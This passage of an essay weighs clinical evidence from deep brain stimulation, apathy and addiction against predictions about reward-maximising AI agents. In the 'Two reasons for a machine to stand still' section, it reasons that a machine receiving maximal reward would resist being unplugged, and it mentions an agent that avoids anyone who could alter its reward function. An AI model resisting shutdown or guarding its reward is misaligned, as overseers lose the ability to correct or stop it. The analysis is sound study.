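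*Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders* (Khosravi, 2025) reports that, across brain targets, about 48% of depressed patients eventually respond (usually meaning that their depression scores fall by at least half) and 35% recover almost completely. But trials that compared active with sham stimulation found no significant difference overall, and studies without blinding reported improvements more than 20 percentage points larger than randomised ones did.

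Khosravi suggests several reasons why sham patients improve. Inserting the electrode may cause slight tissue damage that helps, patients expect to get better, and depression fluctuates on its own. The sham periods have also been short, while the full benefit may take many months. Some patients relapsed when their batteries ran out and improved when doctors replaced the batteries, which supports a real effect. A longer comparison should help settle the matter. A registry entry on Syfrah describes a German-led trial of medial forebrain bundle stimulation in which the comparison group's stimulators stay off for four months after surgery.

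Two recent studies measured interest separately from other symptoms of depression, and their results conflict. *Deep brain stimulation improves symptoms across all dimensions in treatment-resistant depression* (Runia, Mol and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 42 Dutch patients. Seventeen had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, and the others had them in the internal capsule, a band of fibres beside the nucleus accumbens. Among patients who improved by at least 25%, the group of symptoms that includes low mood and loss of interest in work and activities improved most at first, while sleep recovered more slowly. But this analysis excluded everyone who improved less, and the study had no sham group.

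Surgeons in Shanghai gave 26 patients electrodes that reached both the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a structure involved in fear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* that 13 patients responded, nine of whom recovered almost completely. Anxiety, quality of life and disability improved significantly. Scores for interest and pleasure also rose, but that result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Electrical activity in the bed nucleus before treatment predicted who got better, whereas activity in the nucleus accumbens was unrelated to recovery. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from reducing fear and distress rather than from raising reward.

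These results come from the part of the study in which everyone knew the current was on, and the team is publishing its sham comparison separately. The improvement in disability is still relevant because that scale measures how much illness disrupts a person's work, social life and family life, so a patient who felt wonderful but stayed in bed shouldn't score well on it. The trials give no sign that successful stimulation makes depressed people idle, but they also don't record which goals people had before they fell ill or which of those they took up again.

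### Why the same tract exhausts rats and helps patients

It seems odd to treat people by stimulating fibres that drive rats to collapse. Monkeys can be just as determined to get stimulation. Pallikaras and Shizgal recount an unpublished story about macaques that wouldn't let go of the device that triggered it. The experimenter wasn't strong enough to pull the device away, so a mechanic at the air-force base where they worked rigged up an aeroplane's landing-gear motor to do it.

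Pallikaras and Shizgal regard this behaviour as the opposite of depression. Depressed people seem to like sweet tastes about as much as anyone else, but they are less willing to make an effort for rewards and expect less from them. Stimulation could therefore help without giving them any pleasure. It might increase the value they remember a reward having, or make the effort of getting it seem smaller.

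Suppose, with invented numbers, that a depressed woman expects 2 units of reward from going bowling and 1 from phoning a friend, and the effort of doing either feels like 4. She does neither. If a steady current adds 3 to what she expects from each, bowling is worth 5 and phoning is worth 4, so she goes bowling, which she already preferred. A steady current can raise the value of many activities in this way without changing their order. A lever that a rat presses for stimulation might instead add 10 to the value of pressing and nothing to the value of food. Stimulating one tract could therefore have opposite effects on goals, depending on whether the current is steady or comes from pressing a lever or button.

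The other part of their account is the convergence model, which holds that thick fibres and dopamine fibres influence behaviour by separate routes. It rests on an experiment in which Shizgal's group genetically modified rats' dopamine cells to respond to light, then let the rats work for flashes delivered straight to those cells. The drug made these rats accept a lower frequency of flashes, though it hadn't changed the frequency rats would accept when they worked for electrical pulses. If the electrical pulses had worked only through dopamine cells, the drug should have changed the rats' behaviour in the same way in both experiments.

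The model helps explain why stimulant drugs, which also boost dopamine, are poor treatments for depression. They lift people's mood briefly, but two large trials of one stimulant, lisdexamfetamine, found no clinical benefit when it was added to other treatment. The pulses doctors deliver to the human medial forebrain bundle are also too short to excite thin dopamine fibres easily, and they arrive faster than rodent dopamine cells can keep firing. So relief probably depends at least partly on the thick fibres.

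Pallikaras and Shizgal acknowledge that long randomised trials haven't yet shown a clear advantage over sham stimulation. Their account explains well how the treatment could work, but it can't replace that missing evidence. It does help explain the cathedral visit, which the patient planned without feeling any happier.

### When stimulation causes mania

The current can also give people goals they would normally reject. *Agency and intervention* (Roskies, 2015) lists mania, compulsive gambling and hypersexuality among the side effects of deep brain stimulation, and says they typically disappear when the stimulation stops. Mania is a state of extreme energy and elation in which people may spend recklessly or believe they can do anything. Some people with Parkinson's disease develop it after doctors stimulate the subthalamic nucleus.

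The quick recovery suggests that the current changes how strongly something attracts a person in the moment, without permanently replacing what they care about. If the person had learned to value gambling from the stimulation, in the way the learning equation describes, that value should have taken time to fade after the doctors turned the current down. Even after recovering, the person may still have debts or a damaged marriage.

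Stimulating the reward circuit doesn't always make people reckless. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012) found that one man receiving this stimulation for alcohol addiction made more careful choices in a gambling task when the current was on.

Roskies argues that we should judge an intervention by what it does to a person's abilities, such as acting for reasons, resisting impulses and wanting things they endorse. She imagines a man whose damaged brain prevents him from carrying out his decisions, and a neuroscientist who sends a pulse across the damaged area each time he makes one. The pulse intervenes in his brain, but it helps him do what he wants. Depressed patients who recover may be in a similar position. An intervention that causes mania usually fails her test, because the person can't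 resist urges they later disown.

It can be hard to tell where ordinary joy ends and mania begins. Voigt (2021) interviewed people with Parkinson's disease for *Bodily Felt Freedom* and argues that some of their elation after surgery came from being able to move freely again. Anyone might be euphoric after years of being unable to control their body. But one patient, while euphoric, heard himself repeat "You just do it now" even as he told himself it was wrong. He wondered whether the stimulation was influencing his will.

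In 2004, the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a man with Parkinson's disease who had a subthalamic stimulator. With it on, he could move reasonably well but was manic, and medication didn't control the mania. When doctors turned the stimulation down, his mind cleared, but he was severely disabled and confined to bed. He could live in a nursing home without the stimulation or in a psychiatric hospital with it. The doctors asked him while the stimulation was off and he was competent to decide, and he chose to have the stimulation and live in the psychiatric hospital.

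We can't dismiss his choice as an effect of the current, because he made it while the current was off. He chose a state in which he would have worse judgement and different urges. An agent that protected its goals above everything else would avoid such a change, as Everitt and colleagues' planning agent avoided anyone who could alter its reward function. But this man could do little for any of his goals from bed, so keeping them intact had little practical value. The prediction that people will preserve their goals is weaker when doing so means giving up something else they badly need.

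### How common are changes in personality?

Some reports describe changes beyond a single episode of mania. Schermer mentions a 39-year-old woman with OCD. After a week of stimulation, she had changed so much that her parents said they would have believed in a miracle if she had been on a pilgrimage. Other patients have felt estranged from their former selves. Roskies says the clinical literature shows that such alienation is "not uncommon".

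The ethicist Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues challenged that impression in 2018, in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found many that discussed changes to personality or identity, but few first-hand studies that had looked for them. They argued that much of the debate relied on single cases and speculation. They didn't deny that some patients experience such changes, and Gilbert had interviewed patients about feeling unlike themselves.

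Both sides may be right, since the published cases could be genuine and still be a poor guide to how common such changes are. As with compulsive self-stimulation, doctors are more likely to write up a startling change than an uneventful recovery. It is also hard to tell what the current has changed, because Parkinson's disease and depression alter behaviour, and so do the drugs for them, which doctors often adjust after surgery. A woman who becomes talkative and ambitious may seem like a stranger to a husband who met her when she was ill, but like her old self to her sister. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask patients and their families about the patients' character and aims before the operation, and again afterwards with the stimulator on and off.

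### Would patients want more if they could have it?

Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered the treatment of depression with deep brain stimulation, thinks targeting the reward system is naive. She told Frank that people would end up demanding "more and more current". She instead targets area 25, a small region of cortex that is connected to the reward circuit and seems to be overactive in depression. She compares stimulating it to taking a foot off the brake.

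One of Mayberg's patients, who once had a drinking problem, went home after surgery and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated. Mayberg had to explain that this would not happen. The treatment had weakened her illness, but she would have to find something to fill her life herself. Removing misery may make people able to pursue goals without giving them any goals to pursue.

Schlaepfer replied that he had never seen even hypomania, a milder form of mania, in patients with stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle. If the current was too high, he said, the worst they felt was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. His testimony is useful evidence against Mayberg's prediction, but he is a leading advocate of the treatment, and his patients didn't control the dose. What happened to Synofzik's patient, whose electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, is closer to what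 Mayberg feared.

A limit on the current can explain why that man didn't get more, and perhaps why we don't know what he would have done with it. It doesn't explain why most patients aren't known for demanding more. For the three people in Schlaepfer's first study, one likely reason is that they couldn't feel the current at all. But if they had a button, they might still learn to press it without being able to say what was good about the pulse, just as the cocaine users worked for a dose they couldn't feel.

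As Rossi and Stutz's tapes suggested, the cap on stimulation may protect these patients less than the fact that nothing they do increases the reward. Clinicians have both capped the stimulation and kept patients from controlling it, so we can't tell from the human cases how much each precaution contributes.

Pallikaras and Shizgal propose stimulating a rat's medial forebrain bundle continuously, as doctors do with patients, and measuring how hard the rat works for extra bursts. If the steady current made the rat work harder, that would support Mayberg's worry about demands for more stimulation. If the rat worked less, a constant supply might satisfy some of the desire for reward. Only two studies had tested anything like this by 2022, and in one of them the steady current was off while the rats were working.

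## When changes to the reward circuit make people inactive

The idleness prediction is about an agent that stops working because it has all the reward it wants. Strokes, surgery and drugs that alter the reward circuit can make people stop working, cooking or even getting out of bed. Most of the clinical evidence fits the explanation that nothing motivates these people to act better than the explanation that they have all the reward they want, though some of them may look like Bach's AI to an observer.

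### People who do nothing unless prompted

In 1981, the Paris neurologist Dominique Laplane described a patient who became almost completely inactive after a wasp sting, without paralysis or any obvious loss of intelligence. He then saw the same change in a second patient after carbon monoxide poisoning. Both patients seemed to have small areas of damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the nucleus accumbens and the subthalamic nucleus. They could still think and act but hardly ever started to do either on their own, a condition Laplane called loss of psychic self-activation.

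Habib's *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004) describes a 60-year-old professor with small strokes in the caudate nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia. He used to start work at 3 a.m. and loved gardening and fine food, but within a few weeks he lost interest in all of it. In seven years of appointments, he never started the conversation. He sat motionless until the neurologist asked him something, then gave a short, sensible answer. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always said he had been thinking of nothing.

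People with this kind of inactivity will usually act for a while when prompted. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man with a tumour pressing on his basal ganglia who spent whole days in bed but ate, dressed and washed when his family told him to. A few weeks earlier, he had stopped moving while swimming in his pool and sunk to the bottom. He knew that he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he only kicked when he saw his daughter coming to rescue him. A young woman with the same condition lay on a beach for hours after the shade had moved off her. She felt the heat but didn't move, and got second-degree burns.

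Some patients do repeat pointless actions, such as counting ceiling tiles. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues (1989) saw similarities to obsessive-compulsive disorder. Recovery is rare, according to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, a more recent case report.

The patients are not usually distressed. The professor never seemed bored or anxious, and Baars (2002), in *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain*, writes that people with this condition have "too much peace of mind". A satisfied person should still like some things more than others, but another of Habib's patients, a retired policeman, ate dishes he used to dislike as contentedly as his old favourites, and didn't ask for food even after 24 hours without any. A teacher said that her nephew's death was tragic and would once have devastated her, but was no longer such a big deal. These patients seem to have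 lost joy along with misery, though Habib acknowledges that they may feel more than they show.

*Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) helps to show what has gone wrong. In the experiment, 13 patients squeezed a handgrip, sometimes as hard as they were told to and sometimes to win money, with a harder squeeze winning more. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises slightly when a person is excited. The patients followed instructions as well as a comparison group with unmedicated Parkinson's disease, and their skin conductance responded to the sums of money in the same way. But unlike the comparison group, they didn't squeeze harder when more money was at stake.

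These people could produce the force, and their bodies responded to the reward, but the reward no longer affected how hard they tried. If they had simply had all the reward they wanted, we would expect their skin not to respond to the money either.

### A case after brain surgery

Only one published case seems to connect this condition with deep brain stimulation. *Transient loss of psychic self-activation following bilateral thalamic ventral intermediate nucleus stimulation* (Marques-Matos, Braz and colleagues, 2017) describes a 61-year-old woman who had electrodes implanted in both sides of her thalamus to treat a tremor. After the operation she became slow, and then apathetic. She was awake and could walk, but she made little eye contact and didn't respond to questions or commands. She recovered completely over the next ten days.

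The current probably did not make her inactive by giving her so much reward that she stopped caring about anything else. Her state stayed the same when the doctors changed the stimulation settings, and it disappeared while the stimulator was still treating her tremor. A scan showed a small area of swelling near the left electrode, and Marques-Matos and colleagues suspect that putting in the electrodes had briefly disturbed the circuits involved in purposeful behaviour. Unlike most of Laplane's patients, she ignored requests, so she may not have had quite the same condition.

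### Apathy after surgery for Parkinson's disease

A milder loss of motivation, which doctors call apathy, is much more common. Estimates of how often it follows subthalamic stimulation range from 21 to 78%, according to *A multicenter double-blind randomized crossover study*, the protocol for a recent trial. Many of these patients might have become apathetic anyway, because around 40% of people with Parkinson's disease do (*Feasibility and acceptability of high-intensity interval training for apathy*). *Apathy following Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation of Subthalamic Nucleus in Parkinson's Disease* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) pooled nine studies and found that apathy scores rose modestly after surgery, by about a third of a standard deviation.

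Stiep, Ramirez-Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Apathy and Volume of Tissue Activated (VTA)*, found that a year after surgery, 27.5% of patients had improved by at least five points on an apathy scale, while 11.3% had got worse by more than five.

One suspected cause is the reduction in dopamine drugs that doctors usually make once a stimulator controls a patient's movement symptoms. *Non-motor dopamine withdrawal syndrome after surgery for Parkinson's disease* (Thobois, Ardouin and colleagues, 2010) followed 63 patients, none of whom had been apathetic before surgery. Their doctors stopped dopamine agonists on the day of the operation and cut total dopamine medication by 82% within a month. Over the following year, 34 patients became apathetic, typically after four or five months. Sixteen of them also became depressed for a time, so not all were as untroubled as Habib's professor.

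The apathetic patients could still move, and their movement symptoms had improved as much as everyone else's. Before surgery, 21 of the 63 patients had behavioural addictions, and four of those 21 also took their dopamine drugs compulsively. All of these problems disappeared after surgery. So some patients had done too much on high doses of dopamine drugs, and many did too little on low doses. This is the opposite of what we would expect if high reward made people idle.

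Patients with the largest cuts in medication were no more likely than others to become apathetic. Those most at risk were patients whose mood and anxiety had already risen and fallen with their medication. Scans of 25 patients suggested that the apathetic ones could also release less dopamine of their own. The same cut in medication could therefore have left one patient with enough dopamine and another with too little.

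This explanation is plausible, but other studies suggest it is incomplete. *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson’s Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology* cites a meta-analysis in which apathy increased after surgery whether or not doctors had tapered the drugs. Stiep and colleagues found that apathy was only weakly linked to medication, and more strongly linked to current spreading into the part of the subthalamic nucleus involved in emotion. The stimulation itself may therefore cause some of the apathy. That wouldn't mean the stimulation satisfies people, since stimulating this nucleus often has much the same effect as destroying it.

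Treatment offers a better test of whether too much reward makes patients inactive. If it does, drugs that act like dopamine should make them worse, or at least not help. In *Apathy following subthalamic stimulation in Parkinson disease*, a small study without a placebo group, six weeks of the dopamine agonist ropinirole improved apathy in every patient but one, by 54% on average.

A controlled trial of a similar drug had a smaller but still clear result. *Parkinsonian apathy responds to dopaminergic stimulation of D2/D3 receptors with piribedil* (2013) describes 37 patients with apathy after subthalamic surgery. For 12 weeks, 19 took piribedil and 18 took a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Apathy scores fell by 34.6% on the drug and 3.2% on the placebo. Twelve patients left early, mostly because they couldn't tolerate the symptoms of low dopamine. That makes the size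 of the benefit uncertain, but more people dropped out of the placebo group.

A shortage of dopamine doesn't fully explain apathy, however. The review *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* notes that apathy can persist despite adequate medication, and that some patients have both apathy and an impulse control disorder. Someone who gambles compulsively and has lost interest in everything else is better described as redirected than inactive, even if they score as apathetic on a questionnaire.

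### Dopamine and effort

Dopamine drugs can also restore drive after a stroke. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had been exuberant and sociable until strokes damaged the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain. He lost his job and couldn't rouse himself to claim unemployment benefit. He had been a keen music lover, but he never set up his music system after moving flats because he "couldn't be bothered".

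KD had to look as quickly as possible at a target that appeared on his left or right. Only one side paid money, and that side changed every 10 to 14 turns. Healthy volunteers moved their eyes 13 milliseconds sooner toward the paying side, but KD moved his only 1 millisecond sooner. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, the difference was 27 milliseconds. It faded after four weeks without medication and returned when he took ropinirole. On ropinirole he also became more talkative, took more interest in events around him and found a job.

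KD was only one patient, and he might have found work anyway. But practice or hope can't easily explain the effect on his eye movements, which came and went with the drugs. Adam and colleagues doubt that levodopa only helped him learn, since learning should have carried over better into the weeks without it. More likely, he needed dopamine at the time to turn the prospect of a reward into effort.

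Experiments in which healthy people took haloperidol, a dopamine-blocking antipsychotic, support this. In *The role of dopamine in dynamic effort-reward integration*, volunteers on a placebo kept up an effort for longer when the reward was large. Haloperidol reduced this effect of reward size, but only when people were certain what they would get. In *The effects of haloperidol on motor vigour and movement fusion*, the drug slowed the arm movements of people who were earning rewards but not of people who weren't, so it didn't just make everyone sluggish. In *Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease*, Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2015) tested how hard people with the disease would squeeze a handgrip for different rewards, and found that dopamine medication made them more willing to exert effort.

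Animals given haloperidol also work less, and not because they are full. In *Pharmacological characterisation of the effort for reward task*, mice on a high dose worked less for the better food but ate as much of the free food as before. Tetrabenazine, which depletes dopamine instead of blocking it, didn't reduce their work in this experiment. In *Refining the study of decision-making in animals*, haloperidol made rodents choose a large reward less often when it took a lot of work. They more often made no choice at all, rather than switching to the small, easy reward.

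### Can too much reward make people stop?

The evidence that people become inactive because they have too much reward is much weaker. The obvious example is someone slumped in a chair after injecting heroin, who may well feel that they need nothing else. But opioids also make people drowsy, and a surgical patient on morphine can fall asleep without feeling any euphoria. Slumping alone therefore doesn't show whether the person is contented or sedated.

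Stimulants such as cocaine are a better test, because they cause euphoria without sedation. Thobois and colleagues summarise research in which stimulant users feel high when the drug releases a large amount of dopamine, and become apathetic during abstinence, when their dopamine system is underactive. If intense reward were enough to make people idle, users should become apathetic during the high.

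According to the review *From movement to motivation*, amphetamine usually increases willingness to make an effort, but high doses reduced it in one animal study. This finding gives some support to Byrnes's idea that too much dopamine interferes with thinking. It supports Bach's view less, because an animal may abandon a task when it is too agitated to concentrate, without being satisfied.

Heavy self-stimulation doesn't provide a clear case either. The woman with the dial was inactive but far from satisfied. Olds's rat pressed for 26 hours, slept, and then started again, which suggests that it had stopped from exhaustion. The best hint of real satisfaction still comes from Delgado's three electrode contacts, but we can't tell from a remark during a test whether those patients would have neglected their jobs or families if the current had continued for a month.

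### Two reasons for a machine to stand still

A satisfied machine and a machine with no drive could look the same from outside. Suppose the sorting machine acts only if

w × (extra reward it expects from acting) > effort

Let w be a sorting machine's drive, or how strongly expected reward turns into action. Sorting adds 0.6 to the machine's reward and takes 0.2 in effort, so the machine sorts when w is 1. If it finds a way to receive a reward of 1 per step without doing anything, and sorting can't add to that, it stops because it is satisfied. If its reward is normal but damage reduces w to 0.01, the 0.6 reward is weighted down to 0.006, which is less than the effort of sorting, so the machine stops for lack of drive.

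The two machines respond differently when their owner tries to unplug them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the satisfied machine stands to lose 10 in discounted future reward, so it will resist if it notices the threat and can act. Even if the damaged machine were also receiving 1 per step, the threat would motivate it by only 0.1, which is less than the effort of resisting. It could understand what was about to happen and still do nothing, like Mr. M at the bottom of the pool.

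The comparison depends on effort discouraging action, which it may not do in a program. If it doesn't, weak drive would keep the machine still only if w were exactly zero. A program that has rewritten its reward function to give the maximum whatever happens doesn't prefer any outcome to another. That makes it more like Laplane's patients than like someone enjoying a reward they would hate to lose, though defenders of the idleness prediction might call it satisfied and use it as their example instead.

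Inactivity also doesn't prove that an agent has lost its goals. The damaged machine still expects more reward from sorting than from standing still, and would start sorting again if someone repaired its drive. KD failed to return to work after his strokes, but found a job once ropinirole restored some of his motivation.

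## What addiction does to a person's earlier goals

Only a handful of people have had a button that stimulates their own brain, but millions take drugs that act on the reward circuit. In 2025, 47.5 million Americans had used an illicit drug in the past month, according to SAMHSA (2026), the US government's agency for addiction and mental health. Evidence from drugs is harder to interpret than evidence from electrodes, because drugs also sedate people, make them ill and cost money. But users give themselves each dose, they had other goals before the first one, and researchers have followed some of them for decades.

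### How many users become dependent

Most people who try cocaine do not become dependent on it, which suggests that one taste of a strong reward is usually not enough to take over someone's life. In *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) used interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54 and found that about one in six people who had tried cocaine had been dependent on it at some point. They counted as dependent anyone who had ever shown at least three of nine signs, either for a month or repeatedly over a longer time. The signs included withdrawal symptoms, failed attempts to cut down, and continued use despite knowing that the drug was causing problems.

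In *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2011), Catalina Lopez-Quintero and her colleagues used a later survey to estimate how the risk builds up over time. The table shows their estimates beside the earlier ones. The ten-year figures come from a passage of their paper that Drug Policy Facts reproduces.

| Drug | Users dependent by the time of the 1990–92 interviews | Users dependent within ten years of first use (later survey) | Users dependent at some point in life (later survey) | Time for half of those cases to appear |
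|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 31.9% | 15.6% | 67.5% | 27 years |
| Heroin | 23.1% | – | – | – |
| Cocaine | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 years |
| Alcohol | 15.4% | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13 years |
| Cannabis | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% | 5 years |

The heroin figure is uncertain because only 1.5% of the people in the first survey had tried heroin, so the true share could be between about 12 and 34%. MSUToday's *About 30 percent of new heroin users become dependent* (2018) describes a later study of surveys from 2002 to 2016, in which about 30% of new users became dependent within a year, and 50 to 60% did in some of the recent years. Reason's *Heroin Users Are Less Likely to Be Dependent* uses a broader definition and reports that the share of users who had ever had a heroin problem fell from 63 to 43% between two national surveys. The share of people who become addicted after trying heroin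 may therefore be a quarter or more than half, depending on the year and the definition.

Most people who use most drugs don't become addicted, whereas Byrnes expects that people will become addicted once they have wireheaded. About four in five cocaine users never become dependent, and half of those who do become dependent take about four years or longer to reach that point. In the invented example, by contrast, everyone would have switched to the electrode the next day, because one try raised its learned value above that of an evening with the family.

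These figures describe people who had to pay for their drugs, hide them and find them, and they include many who took a drug only once or twice, so they are weaker evidence about what people would do with an unlimited supply. Tobacco is legal and easy to use all day, and it has the highest lifetime figure by far, although cigarettes don't produce much of a high. But dependence doesn't necessarily redirect a person's goals, since a dependent smoker can keep a job, a marriage and every other goal they had.

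People with less to lose were more often dependent on drugs. In the 1990–92 survey, the odds of having been dependent on an illegal drug, an inhalant, or a medicine taken without a prescription were 3.3 times as high for people out of work as for people with jobs. The odds were about 40% lower for people living with a spouse than for people living alone. Addiction can also make someone lose a job or a marriage, so the survey doesn't show which came first.

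### Mice that accept electric shocks

Even without human circumstances such as jobs or marriages, laboratory mice differ in whether they keep seeking a reward that brings punishment. Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018) describes an experiment in which Vincent Pascoli and his colleagues in Geneva engineered mice so that laser light would activate their dopamine cells. The mice could press a lever to switch on the light, and did so eagerly for 40 minutes a day over almost two weeks. The experimenters then briefly shocked their feet on a third of the occasions, at random. About 60% of the mice kept pressing the lever, and the other 40% cut down sharply.

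In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022) found that 8 of 35 mice accepted shocks to get cocaine, a share they compared with the one in five human users who become addicted. Before the shocks began, those eight had taken no more cocaine than the others and had worked no harder for it when each dose required more effort. So how eagerly an animal takes a drug before punishment does little to predict whether it will stop once taking the drug brings pain.

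Li, Simmler and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic mechanism underlying serotonin modulation of transition to cocaine addiction*, explain why mice are more likely to persist through shocks for direct stimulation of their dopamine cells than for cocaine. Cocaine raises dopamine, but it also raises serotonin, another chemical messenger, which makes persistence less likely. Among mice with a mutation that stops cocaine from raising serotonin, 14 of 25 persisted through the shocks, compared with 3 of 26 ordinary mice. When mice stimulating their dopamine cells also received a drug that raises serotonin, 4 of 26 persisted, compared with 60% of those that got salt water.

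If the same is true of people, surveys of drug users underestimate how tempting a more direct way to trigger the reward signal would be. Even so, 40% of the mice that could directly stimulate their own dopamine cells cut back to avoid a mild shock.

The two groups' brains also differed. In the mice that persisted, a connection had grown stronger between the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps animals make decisions, and the dorsal striatum, which helps start actions. When the Geneva group weakened this connection, persistent mice began to avoid the shocks, and when they strengthened it, mice that had given up started pressing again. The change lasted for six days. In the cocaine experiment, part of the strengthening appeared only during the days of shocks, which suggests that an animal becomes compulsive partly by continuing to press despite the conflict.

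### How long addiction lasts

Many people think of addiction as lifelong. The psychologist Gene Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, used data from the same national survey as Lopez-Quintero's study to plot how long people stay dependent. Half of those who had been dependent on cocaine had stopped using it at harmful levels within about four years. For cannabis it took six years, and for alcohol sixteen. A simple formula fits his curves closely:

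share still dependent after t years = (1 − q)ᵗ

Here q is the chance that someone who is still dependent recovers in a given year. Heyman's half-lives imply that q is about 16% for cocaine, 11% for cannabis and 4% for alcohol. What matters most for our question is that q stays the same. Someone ten years into a cocaine addiction was about as likely to recover in the next year as someone one year in. If addiction steadily wore away everything else a person cared about, q should fall as the years pass. (It could be falling for that reason and rising for another, such as people settling down as they get older, but the two would have to cancel out neatly.)

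But about 5% of the cocaine users were still addicted well into their 40s, and more than 15% of the people with alcoholism were still drinking heavily well into their 60s.

SAMHSA's 2025 survey had similar results. Of the 30.6 million American adults who thought they had ever had a drug or alcohol problem, 73% considered themselves recovered or in recovery. Only 16% of the people who needed treatment that year got any, so many of those who recover probably do it without professional help. Respondents judged their own recovery, though, and the survey leaves out people in jail and homeless people outside shelters (SAMHSA, *Recovery from a Drug or Alcohol Use Problem*, 2025), as well as anyone who has died. Heyman thinks too few people are missing to change his curves much, which is more convincing for cannabis than for heroin.

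Studies that follow particular heroin users show worse outcomes, but they also show many people stopping. In an Australian group with heroin dependence, past-month heroin use fell from 98.7% at the start to 24.4% after 18 to 20 years, with almost all of the fall in the first 11 years, according to *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* describes 581 people whom California committed to treatment in the early 1960s. Their death rate was high, and 33 years later only 56% of the survivors gave urine samples free of opioids.

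### The soldiers who came home

Most American soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam recovered after they came home. Heroin there was cheap, pure and easy to get, and *Beyond America's War on Drugs* reports that 45% of the veterans Lee Robins surveyed had used it or opium during their service. About a fifth had become addicted. The government expected a wave of addicts to come home, but *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* recounts that Robins found only 5% of the addicted men were still addicted in their first year back. In later interviews, about half of the previously addicted men said they had taken heroin again since their return, but only about one in eight had become addicted again within three years.

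Almost everything in these men's lives changed at once. They left behind the heat, the fear and boredom, the friends they used heroin with and the people who sold it. Many had a family, a job or a college place to return to. The army had also begun testing soldiers' urine before it let them fly home, so a man who wanted to leave on time had to stop using heroin for at least a few days. We can't tell which of these changes mattered most. Berridge would emphasize the missing cues, and Heyman the lives the men were going back to.

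These men's earlier goals had evidently survived their addiction. If heroin had replaced what they cared about, they should have gone looking for it in Chicago or Detroit, where it was also for sale. More than a third of the men who had been addicted took heroin again without becoming addicted again. They are perhaps the better evidence, because they weren't simply cut off from the drug.

### Cocaine or five dollars

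Offering drug users money instead of the drug is a less drastic way to find out how much they still want other things. The neuroscientist Carl Hart at Columbia University had regular crack users live on a hospital ward for several weeks. On a typical day they smoked a sample dose without knowing how large it was, then chose several times between another dose of the same size and $5, in cash or as a shop voucher. They usually chose the cocaine if the dose was large, but often took the $5 if it was small, and they gave up the cocaine more often for cash than for vouchers. Hart has said that when he raised the offer to $20, every crack and methamphetamine user took the money, even though they would only receive it at the end of their stay.

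*Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* reports that other laboratories have also found that cocaine users' choices depend on the dose offered. The dose would not be expected to affect their choices if the urge to take cocaine were irresistible.

But someone can turn down a drug today in order to have more of it later. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* reports that people choosing between an opioid and money chose money more often when experimenters told them they could have the opioid for free after the session. Hart's volunteers could likewise have been saving up to buy more crack after they went home. Their choices show that they could plan and compare options, but a careful reward maximiser would do that too, and the choices don't show what they wanted the money for.

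Trials that pay people to stay off drugs are better evidence, because they last for months and participants live at home. The psychologist Stephen Higgins paid cocaine users in vouchers, which the clinic exchanged for goods. The first clean urine test earned $2.50, and each further clean test in a row earned $1.25 more than the last, with a $10 bonus for every three. A failed test reset the payment to $2.50, so a lapse cost more the longer someone had been clean. Someone who passed all 36 tests over 12 weeks earned $997.50.

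In a 1994 trial, Higgins gave 40 patients the same counselling and offered vouchers to half of them. The voucher group stayed continuously off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks, while the others averaged 6 weeks. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others.

Later trials confirm that payment works. In 2021, Hypatia Bolívar and her colleagues pooled studies of patients already taking medication for opioid addiction. Payment improved results by 0.70 standard deviations for cocaine and other stimulants, and by 0.58 for illegal opioids. An effect of 0.70 means the average paid patient did better than about three quarters of the unpaid ones. Most of the benefit seems to fade once the money stops. In another meta-analysis that year, Meredith Ginley and her colleagues found that paid patients had only 1.22 times the odds of being abstinent up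 to a year after treatment.

A few dollars can compete with cocaine even when the risk of losing a job or a child doesn't stop someone from using it. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* suggests that a definite, nearby reward, such as a $10 voucher on Friday, makes people weigh their options. A better life in two years is worth far more, but the paper suggests that a reward so vague and distant never comes to mind at the right moment.

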